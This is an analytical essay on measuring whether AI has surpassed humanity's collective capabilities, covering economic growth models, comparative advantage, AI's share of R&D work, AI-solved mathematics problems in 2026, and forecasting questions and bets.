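The result depends on how easily AI can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is ½ for the harmonic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and infinite for the ordinary average. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold rise in the AI input in each case, assuming that each unit of an input is paid what one more unit would add to output.

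| How the inputs combine | Output (starts at 1) | People's share of income (starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 50% |
| Ordinary average | 500 | 0.1% |

The AI is equally capable in all three rows, but its effect on output varies 250-fold, and the labour share can rise or fall. When people are the bottleneck, their work becomes so scarce relative to AI's that they earn nearly all the income. A forecaster who treats a falling labour share as the sign of superior AI would therefore miss the case in which AI is a thousand times better at its part of the work but people still have to do the rest.

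The timing of growth can also mislead. If the AI input in the harmonic-mean economy doubles every year, output grows 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 0.1% in the tenth. The economy would meet a 15% growth target when AI had only doubled, and would have almost stopped growing by the time AI had improved a thousandfold.

Economists call these weak-link models. One is the O-ring model, which *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) says is named after the defective gasket behind the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Economists mainly disagree about whether the weak links last, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews both sides. Aghion and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the hardest sectors to improve limit growth, even if AI can generate ideas. Jones and Tonetti find that growth slows when the elasticity is below 1, because human labour improves slowly.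 Davidson and colleagues find explosive growth despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The harmonic-mean example assumes that the human step never shrinks. If AI took over half of the testing, the ceiling on output would double, and it would double again with each further halving of the human share. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could continue. In its model, data from automated tasks never wear out, and they improve AI at those tasks and help it take over others. Growth then explodes in finite time even if the tasks depend strongly on one another. The proof does not show that real data are useful for tasks so different from those that produced them, and the paper also finds that a few sectors could automate quickly while human labour still dominated the wider economy.

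Output could grow quickly for decades even with a permanent bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if AI automates 99% of execution, the remaining 1%, human oversight, will still prevent a "singularity". But if people now spend 1% of their effort on that oversight, and it never gets faster, speeding up everything else could raise output up to a hundredfold. At 15% growth a year, reaching that ceiling would take 33 years.

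Growth could also surge without AI exceeding humanity's combined intelligence. Billions of cheap AI systems and robots, each about as able as a competent clerk or electrician, could multiply the world's output of ordinary goods and services even if they couldn't do the work of the best research institutes. A growth target would then be met even though Musk's Davos claim was false.

### Comparative advantage

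Employment is no better a measure, because people can keep their jobs even when AI is better at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that requires giving up the least other output. Suppose that in an hour an AI chip can write 60 contracts or settle six customer complaints, while a person can write one contract or settle two complaints. A firm has 100 hours of each and must settle 200 complaints. It gets 6,000 contracts if people settle the complaints, but only 4,100 if AI settles them and people write contracts.

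- If people settle the complaints, the chips spend all their time on contracts and produce 6,000.
- If AI settles the complaints, it uses 33 chip-hours. The chips produce 4,000 contracts in the remaining time and the people write 100, for a total of 4,100.

The firm therefore gains 1,900 contracts by giving people a job that AI does three times as fast.

This works only while chips are scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) similarly distinguishes between finite and unlimited computing power. If computing power is finite, human labour can persist simply because automating some tasks would take too much of it. If it is unlimited, the paper has to make the stronger assumption that some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing.

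Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. The AI takes 20 minutes to handle the complaints a person handles in an hour, so the firm will pay the person at most a third of the price of a chip-hour. That limits the hourly wage to $30 when a chip-hour costs $90, and to $1 if chips become so plentiful that a chip-hour costs $3. Full employment would therefore be weak evidence that people were still ahead, although full employment at high wages would suggest that AI was scarce or that people could still do something it couldn't.

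### Forecasts of explosive growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related events. One question was whether the world's real GDP in any year up to 2100 would exceed 115% of the highest GDP in any earlier year. At 15% a year, output doubles in five years. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes growth that only restores lost output. If world output fell from 100 to 85 in a war and then returned to 100, it would have grown almost 18%, but the question would not resolve yes.

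Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median probability of explosive growth was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. Both groups thought AGI was far more likely. The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world comparably, but only a 3.8% chance of a year of 15% growth by then. They evidently thought AI could replace people without producing such growth.

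However, the answers to the follow-up survey were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, and the experts gave 16% and 10%. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so some respondents must have contradicted themselves, possibly because the survey called the event "transformative AI" in one question and described the growth in the other. The sample of AI specialists was also small. Five had a median of 25% in the tournament, while 23 had a median of 5% in the survey.

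The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would predict now. Metaculus forecasters have since estimated how many years "before (or after)" AGI the world's GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. In late 2024 their forecast was 3.43 years, presumably after AGI. If that is right, a growth target would detect AGI several years late.

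### AI's share of the work

Measuring AI's share of cognitive work directly would avoid the delay, but it requires a complete list of that work. Researchers usually start from the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. If the missing tasks are harder to automate than the listed ones, estimates based on the database will overstate AI's share.

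The available figures also tend to measure how widely people use AI rather than how much work it does. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 49% of jobs can use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. If every job had the same number of tasks, AI could be useful in anywhere from 12% to 62% of all tasks. The study used Claude to analyze its own conversations with consumers and business customers, which Anthropic (2026) collected. It found that people used AI to assist them slightly more often than to do a whole task.

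In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides an AI company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each.

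Any such percentage depends on how the tasks are weighted. A laboratory's staff might spend 60% of their hours writing code and 40% choosing experiments. AI then takes over the coding and writes ten times as much code, while people go on choosing experiments. AI now leads in one of the two tasks, so its share is 50% if the tasks count equally. Its share is 60% if they are weighted by the hours each used to take, and 94% if they are weighted by the hours people would need to do all of today's work. All three weightings are defensible, but only the third reflects how much more code the laboratory produces.

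Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The additional speedup could come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, or from more chips and staff.

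Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when people work faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic said that doubling it would require a gain about ten times the fourfold one it observed, which implies working about 40 times as fast. Because these estimates are so far apart, measuring productivity or AI's share of the work does little to predict how soon AI will outdo its developers.

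Outsiders can't easily check the 26%, because the evidence consists of confidential work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check whether the ratings were honest, but they would still have to decide whether to accept the company's definition of "led".

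Some other indicators would require less judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of staff. An accountant could verify the capital share, although it would also rise if a company trained larger models.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, instead proposes measuring how much output would fall if the people left. She would consider AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She argues that every major sector today would lose all its output, since even the most mechanised farm would stop without people. This measure is more relevant to Musk's claim than the share of work AI does, because AI could do 99% of a job and still produce nothing without the person who does the rest. No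 company will fire its researchers to test this, but a company could give AI agents a self-contained project and forbid anyone to help for three months.

### The case for economic targets

Official statistics still have advantages over private ones. They are public, and statistical agencies will almost certainly still be publishing them in 2031, when today's benchmarks may no longer be in use. They are also hard to fake. A developer can train a model on test questions, but raising GDP requires selling things that people want. Some governments do manipulate their figures, but many would have to do so at once to produce a false figure of 15% for world growth.

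Economy-wide measures also cover the coordination that tests of individual workers miss. In records going back to 1960, the world economy has never grown by as much as 8% in a year, so 15% growth in a year would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened. Such growth may matter more to a government planning its taxes and pensions than whether AI is smarter than humanity.

GDP measures the value of what people buy, and AI can reduce that value by making things cheap. If legal advice became a thousand times cheaper and people used ten times as much of it, spending on legal advice would fall by 99%, and further improvements would hardly affect GDP. Conversely, building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs is useless.

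A slow economy in 2031 would therefore do little to refute Musk, since bottlenecks could explain it as well as weak AI could. Productivity figures for individual industries would help distinguish the two explanations. If output per hour rose tenfold in software and insurance, where most of the work is mental, but stayed flat in construction and nursing, bottlenecks would be the more likely explanation. If output per hour stayed flat in software too, despite heavy use of AI, the claim that AI had surpassed humanity would be much harder to defend.

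## Problems that institutions have solved

Discoveries show up slowly in economic statistics, if at all. It is more direct to compare AI's output with what organised human effort has produced, such as proofs, vaccines and treaties. This comparison became much easier in mathematics in 2026, when AI began to settle problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

### Four results from 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture states that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

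An AI-generated algorithm from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which takes a number of steps whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

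Mathematicians had already proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in about 15,000 pages. On 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had translated the proof into computer-checkable form in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and several independent programs checked every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the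 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### How long a problem stood

News reports usually convey the size of such a result by the age of the problem, but age is a weak measure of difficulty. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, looked at conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that their survival fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. The share still open after t years is then

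2^(−t/117)

After 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis, 37% of conjectures would still be open, so its survival is not unusual. On an exponential curve, an old conjecture is also as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures people remember, which may distort the curve.

Age doesn't measure effort either. A problem can stay unsolved for eighty years because thousands of people failed to solve it or because only ten people tried. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted, when it introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, that early AI solutions were hard to interpret for this reason. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

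### AI against a whole profession

Binder (2026) offers a better measure in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many of them people and AI had resolved. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people using them resolved almost a third of the top 300, including 32 of the top 100. The previous record for the top 100 was four in a whole year.

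Few other measures come this close to comparing AI with a large, real human collective. The human side is everyone who worked on these problems over fifty years, and the problems were chosen by a mechanical rule. The AI results also aren't concentrated in explicit counterexamples, which some mathematicians thought AI was especially good at finding. These make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

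Binder converts the six-month totals into annual rates of 38% to 95%, depending on the problems' rank. These rates may be misleading. If today's models can solve only a third of the list, they would finish that third within months, and the rate would then drop to zero until somebody built a better model. Most mathematicians also work on problems far below the top 300, so the profession's rate of 1% a year is well below what it could have achieved by concentrating on the top 300.

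A list of open problems is also biased, because it contains only problems that people have failed to solve. Suppose people and AI are equally able, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving any problem. People try 1,000 problems and leave 500 unsolved. AI then solves 250 of those, so it seems to have outdone humanity 250 times. But if AI had tried all 1,000, it would also have failed on about 250 that people had solved. Binder partly avoids this bias by comparing rates, since his human rate also counts only problems that were still open at the time.

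### The cost of a solution

One could also compare the effort each solution took. Binder estimates that a mathematical paper takes 0.37 years of full-time research and uses this as a rough, probably optimistic, figure for how long a person would need to solve one of these problems. At 2,000 hours a year and $100 an hour, that is 740 hours and $74,000. For the nine typical problems with usable data, he puts the AI's average computing cost at $110, so AI appears to be about 670 times cheaper.

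The $110 covers only successful attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October after trying about 4,000, which is nearly ten failures for every success. If a failure costs as much as a success, each solved problem costs about $1,180. Binder estimates that translating a solution into Lean adds an average of $940, which brings the total to about $2,120 and cuts AI's advantage to a factor of 35.

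| Cost per solved problem | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The successful attempt | $74,000 | $110 |
| Failed attempts | Unknown | About $1,070, if failures cost as much as successes |
| Checking | Unknown | $940 |
| Staff who choose problems and direct the search | Included above | Unknown |
| Education or training | Unknown | Unknown share of the model's training cost |

The table's largest omission is probably the cost of people's failed attempts. If 200 mathematicians had each spent a paper's worth of work on a problem without solving it, their work would have cost almost $15 million, and AI's advantage would be in the thousands. Nobody records such failures. Binder complains that AI companies also release the relevant data inconsistently, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

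AI's advantage may also be much smaller on the hardest problems. In September OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and formal checking took another 17. The search alone comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years, and Binder puts its computing cost at $2.7 million. The 10,000 agents were only the successful group, so the true total is higher. Andrew Wiles spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and at $100 an hour his work would cost $1.4 million.

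The classification of finite simple groups needs a different comparison, because Axiom's agents translated a proof that people had already discovered. They should be compared with people doing the same job. Georges Gonthier's team took six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a 255-page part of the classification, and finished in 2012. At that pace, 15,000 pages would take about 350 years. A later team would have been faster, because Gonthier's team had to build many of its tools. Calculating a ratio of effort from Axiom's 24 days would also require the hours its staff worked and the agents' computing costs.

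### Discoveries per researcher

Economists have a way of measuring research effort outside mathematics. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

research productivity = rate of improvement ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity falls in almost every area it examined. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

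A forecaster could use the formula to express AI's contribution as a number of people. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve batteries by 5% a year without AI and by 15% with it. At the old productivity, a 15% improvement would have taken 3,000 researchers, so the AI is worth 2,000 researchers. The same method works for crop yields or chips, where there are no lists of famous conjectures.

This measure can't separate the AI's contribution from the people's, since progress might stop if the 1,000 researchers left. Bloom and his co-authors also calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage. Under that rule, $110 of computing counts as about an hour of human work, so a burst of AI discoveries would look like a sudden rise in human productivity.

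### Problems chosen after the fact

A company that tries thousands of problems and publishes only its successes can look much more capable than it is. OpenAI's 372 results cover about 9% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. It withdrew three proofs within days. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP. But he also thinks that, if the results hold up, theoretical computer science progressed more in a day than in the previous thirty years.

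Researchers who publish their failures give a more useful record. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

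Some problems thought to be open have already been solved. Binder recalls that in October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by Erdős. The problems were so obscure that few people had realised the literature already contained the answers. A forecaster can prevent this kind of selection by choosing the list of problems before anyone tries to solve them.

The problems AI hasn't solved matter as much as the ones it has. Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. According to Pagel (2026), *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, people had solved one before 2026, and AI helped to solve two more this year. The four that remain include P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

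In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, because he thinks the problem requires new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one prediction market's odds that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this an overreaction.

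Progress on elliptic curves has been more gradual. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and a curve's rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. That is fast by human standards, since the record rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. But the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Tracking records like this alongside a list of solved problems is useful because it captures steady progress that the list would miss. Epoch AI includes the search for curves of large rank among its open problems, partly because a program can check any candidate.

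### Who deserves the credit

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. In the note that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

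These accounts are compatible, and neither shows whether Claude needed Alpöge. He may have supplied an idea that Claude could never have found, or only saved it a week of work. Other people and systems contributed too. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, drawing on decades of human research, had proved that at least 67.2% of the function's relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Alpöge's timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

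People might also have proved the hypothesis soon without AI. Williams reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft of about 900 pages without AI assistance. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. AI will have beaten humanity by months if the draft turns out to be right, but possibly by decades if it fails.

Two other disputes concern unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working with Alpöge on a rival solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Shepherd reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the pair's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had informed OpenAI's proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

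The other dispute is about biology. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the hours one person works in ten years. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

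If Anthropic is right that the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents, AI repeated in a day what a specialised laboratory had recently done, which would be impressive evidence of speed. If the work did reach them, the result would show little more than retrieval. Nobody outside the company can tell from the discovery alone which happened.

A company could test whether its model needed human guidance to make a discovery. It would take a version of the model from before the discovery, give it only the literature published by that date, and run it ten times without human guidance. If the model succeeded in most runs, the guidance was helpful but not necessary. If it never succeeded, the credit belongs to the humans and the model together. The company would need to keep the old model and let outsiders supervise the test.

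Written disclosures of AI assistance are a poor substitute. Fortnow (2026) warns in *How Will We Judge?* that once universities use them to assess mathematicians, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A researcher looking for a job has a reason to understate the AI's part, and an AI company preparing to sell shares has a reason to overstate it.

Living mathematicians rely on earlier research too, so AI's reliance on it is less of an objection than it may seem. Quanta Magazine traces part of the background of the Navier–Stokes result to computer simulations of fluids that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo ran in 2013. Any human team would have started from the same papers. This reliance matters only if "all of humanity" includes the dead, whose mathematics AI has not rebuilt from nothing.

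### Answers that nobody can check

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program can check whether a proof is correct. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version of Alpöge's proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end. Mathematicians accepted it anyway, because they only had to confirm that the final statement was the right one and that the checking programs worked.

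A 250,000-page plan for reforming a pension system would fail because no program could verify it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But Williams considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if Yudkowsky is right, we can learn little from the record of 2026 about work for which nobody can agree on a test.

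Checking can also be slow. An AI's ideas for new drugs would have to go through clinical trials, so a count of approved drugs would understate its ability for years.

### Finding a solution and putting it to use

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has had no practical effect on 3-SAT, which engineers solve routinely when they check circuits and software. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use.

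This does not count against the result as mathematics, because the hypothesis was about what happens as problems grow without limit. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the ideas in them would eventually find some. Forecasters who want to know whether AI can do what institutions do should still count working solutions separately from discoveries.

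In computer security, the two counts can be far apart. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. The share will probably rise as maintainers work through the backlog, and AI can write many of the repairs. But if an AI doubled its rate of discovery tomorrow, the percentage would fall even though the AI had become more capable.

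Generations can pass between a discovery and the end of the problem it helps solve. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Most of the work in between was making the vaccine, persuading people to take it and travelling to reach them, and in the last decades health workers tracked down outbreaks village by village. Jenner would get all the credit if we measured discoveries, but the organisations that used his discovery would get most of it if we measured cases of smallpox.

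### Courts, parliaments and treaties

Some institutions exist to reach decisions that people will accept. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took until 1987 to agree to limit these gases in the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations later ratified. An AI might have worked out the chemistry and drafted the treaty within a day, but governments would still have had to agree to the treaty before it bound them.

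The same is true of a law or a court ruling. Parliament's vote is part of what makes a bill a law, so an AI can't make a law faster by writing a better bill. It could replace parliament only if people decided to give it that authority, and their decision might depend on trust, habit or fear as much as on the AI's ability.

Researchers measure how well governments work, but their measures are only partly useful for comparing AI with humanity. The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator combines surveys and expert ratings to compare governments with one another. An AI system that has no citizens can't have a position on it, just as humanity can't have a c score. Alberto Chong and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, measured performance directly by posting ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries and recording whether and how soon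 the post offices returned them. This tests whether an organisation does its routine work, but an AI could take the test only if it ran a postal service.

Routine mental work is easier to compare. A court's clearance rate, for example, is the number of cases it closes divided by the number it receives. An AI could write 10,000 judgments in a day, but this would show only that it writes quickly. A better measure is how many disputes those judgments would end, with the losing side paying instead of appealing or ignoring the ruling.

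Researchers could test this with small disputes, such as those between online sellers and their customers. They would randomly assign pairs of volunteers to an AI or a professional human mediator, then count how many pairs reached an agreement and were still keeping it a year later. Even if the AI did better, the result would not carry over to a constitutional court or a peace conference, where the parties often refuse a settlement that would leave both better off because they distrust whoever proposed it.

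Whether solving these problems belongs in the comparison depends on how the claim is worded. On a plain reading, Musk's October 2024 forecast about what all humans can do combined includes passing laws and ending wars, but an AI could fulfil his Davos forecast without anyone agreeing to obey it.

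## Writing a question that can be resolved

Unlike group tests, work benchmarks and economic statistics, some questions, markets and bets were written specifically to settle forecasts about superintelligence. Most of them show how easily the wording can differ from what the forecasters wanted to know.

### Questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Since December 2021, Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 42 months in November 2024 and about 33 in October 2025, and Metaculus showed 28 in October 2026. The latest forecast is very uncertain, with its middle half running from eight months to almost ten years.

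The question counts an AI as superintelligent only if it can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. That includes top-level sport, though the AI may design robots to play it. Like most definitions of superintelligence, this one compares AI with individuals, but it would still exclude an AI that outperformed every research institute if its robots could not play football as well as the best humans.

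Timing starts when weak AGI is achieved, as defined in a separate question. That question requires a single system that can pass a certain kind of Turing test, get 90% on a common-sense reading test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system's training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit was a sensible precaution against memorisation when the question opened, but developers now train models on much of the internet, so a very capable AI could fail on this requirement alone. The Turing test is modelled on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a new contest.

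In October 2026 the weak AGI question was still open. Its median date was September 2027, only a month earlier than it had been two years before, although AI had since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Forecasters also put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, all of which had already passed. Some of those predictions may have been out of date, but others presumably came from people who thought that an AI could already pass but that nobody had run the tests.

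Critics have long complained that these criteria are too easy, because a system built for the four narrow tests might pass them without being general. The criteria can also be too hard to meet, since a general system might never take the tests. Metaculus has a stricter question about "strong" AGI, but traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its criteria would also prove too weak. The market's creator will resolve it by whether he feels comfortable calling the system that meets those criteria AGI.

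Another market on Manifold uses polls instead of criteria. Every month, users vote on whether weak AGI exists and, in a second poll, whether weak superintelligence exists. The polls define neither term, except to say that the system need not handle physical objects. The market resolves yes if a majority says weak superintelligence exists within six months after a majority says weak AGI does. Its creator considers this more scientific than criteria chosen by one person. The method will certainly produce an answer, but that answer will reflect how Manifold's users interpret the two terms. A different group of voters could change the results without any change in AI.

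Manifold's *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* offered thresholds from about 200 up to 2,280, which is ten times 228, the figure its creator took to be the highest IQ on record. The 228 comes from an old method that divided a child's mental age by their actual age. Modern scores only rank people against one another, with a standard deviation of 15. The top person among eight billion would score about 195, so there is nobody to compare with an AI at 250, let alone at 2,280, and the thresholds don't correspond to anything a test could measure.

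### Bets

Marcus (2022) describes drafting a $100,000 bet against Musk, which later rose to $500,000. In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. The offer left out Musk's forecast about all humans because Marcus did not understand it, and in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he asked, "What is sentient compute?"

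The bet Marcus did offer heavily favoured him. As he explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he could win by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, even if AI beat people at the other 9,999 tasks out of 10,000. At the end of 2025, the review *2025 in AI predictions* judged Musk's forecast about single humans "mostly false", but said AI's uneven abilities made the forecast hard to evaluate.

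Marcus found a more willing opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing Pulitzer-calibre books or Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. At those odds, Brundage needed to be at least 91% confident of winning (10 ÷ 11) for the bet to be worthwhile. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning in January 2025.

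The bet has several features worth copying. It allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task, so the AI can't win through unlimited spending, or lose just because no company saw a commercial reason to build a system that writes Oscar-calibre screenplays. It doesn't allow an entry made up of ten unrelated systems. When the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task of translating proofs into checkable form, the two bettors narrowed it to a trial on 20 papers, all of which the AI must get right.

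But three of the ten tasks depend on the word "calibre", and Brundage needs at least one of them because the other seven aren't enough. The judges have broad discretion and may have to decide two questions on which fair-minded people could disagree: whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a Nobel-calibre discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and whether Alpöge's guidance amounted to "little or no human involvement".

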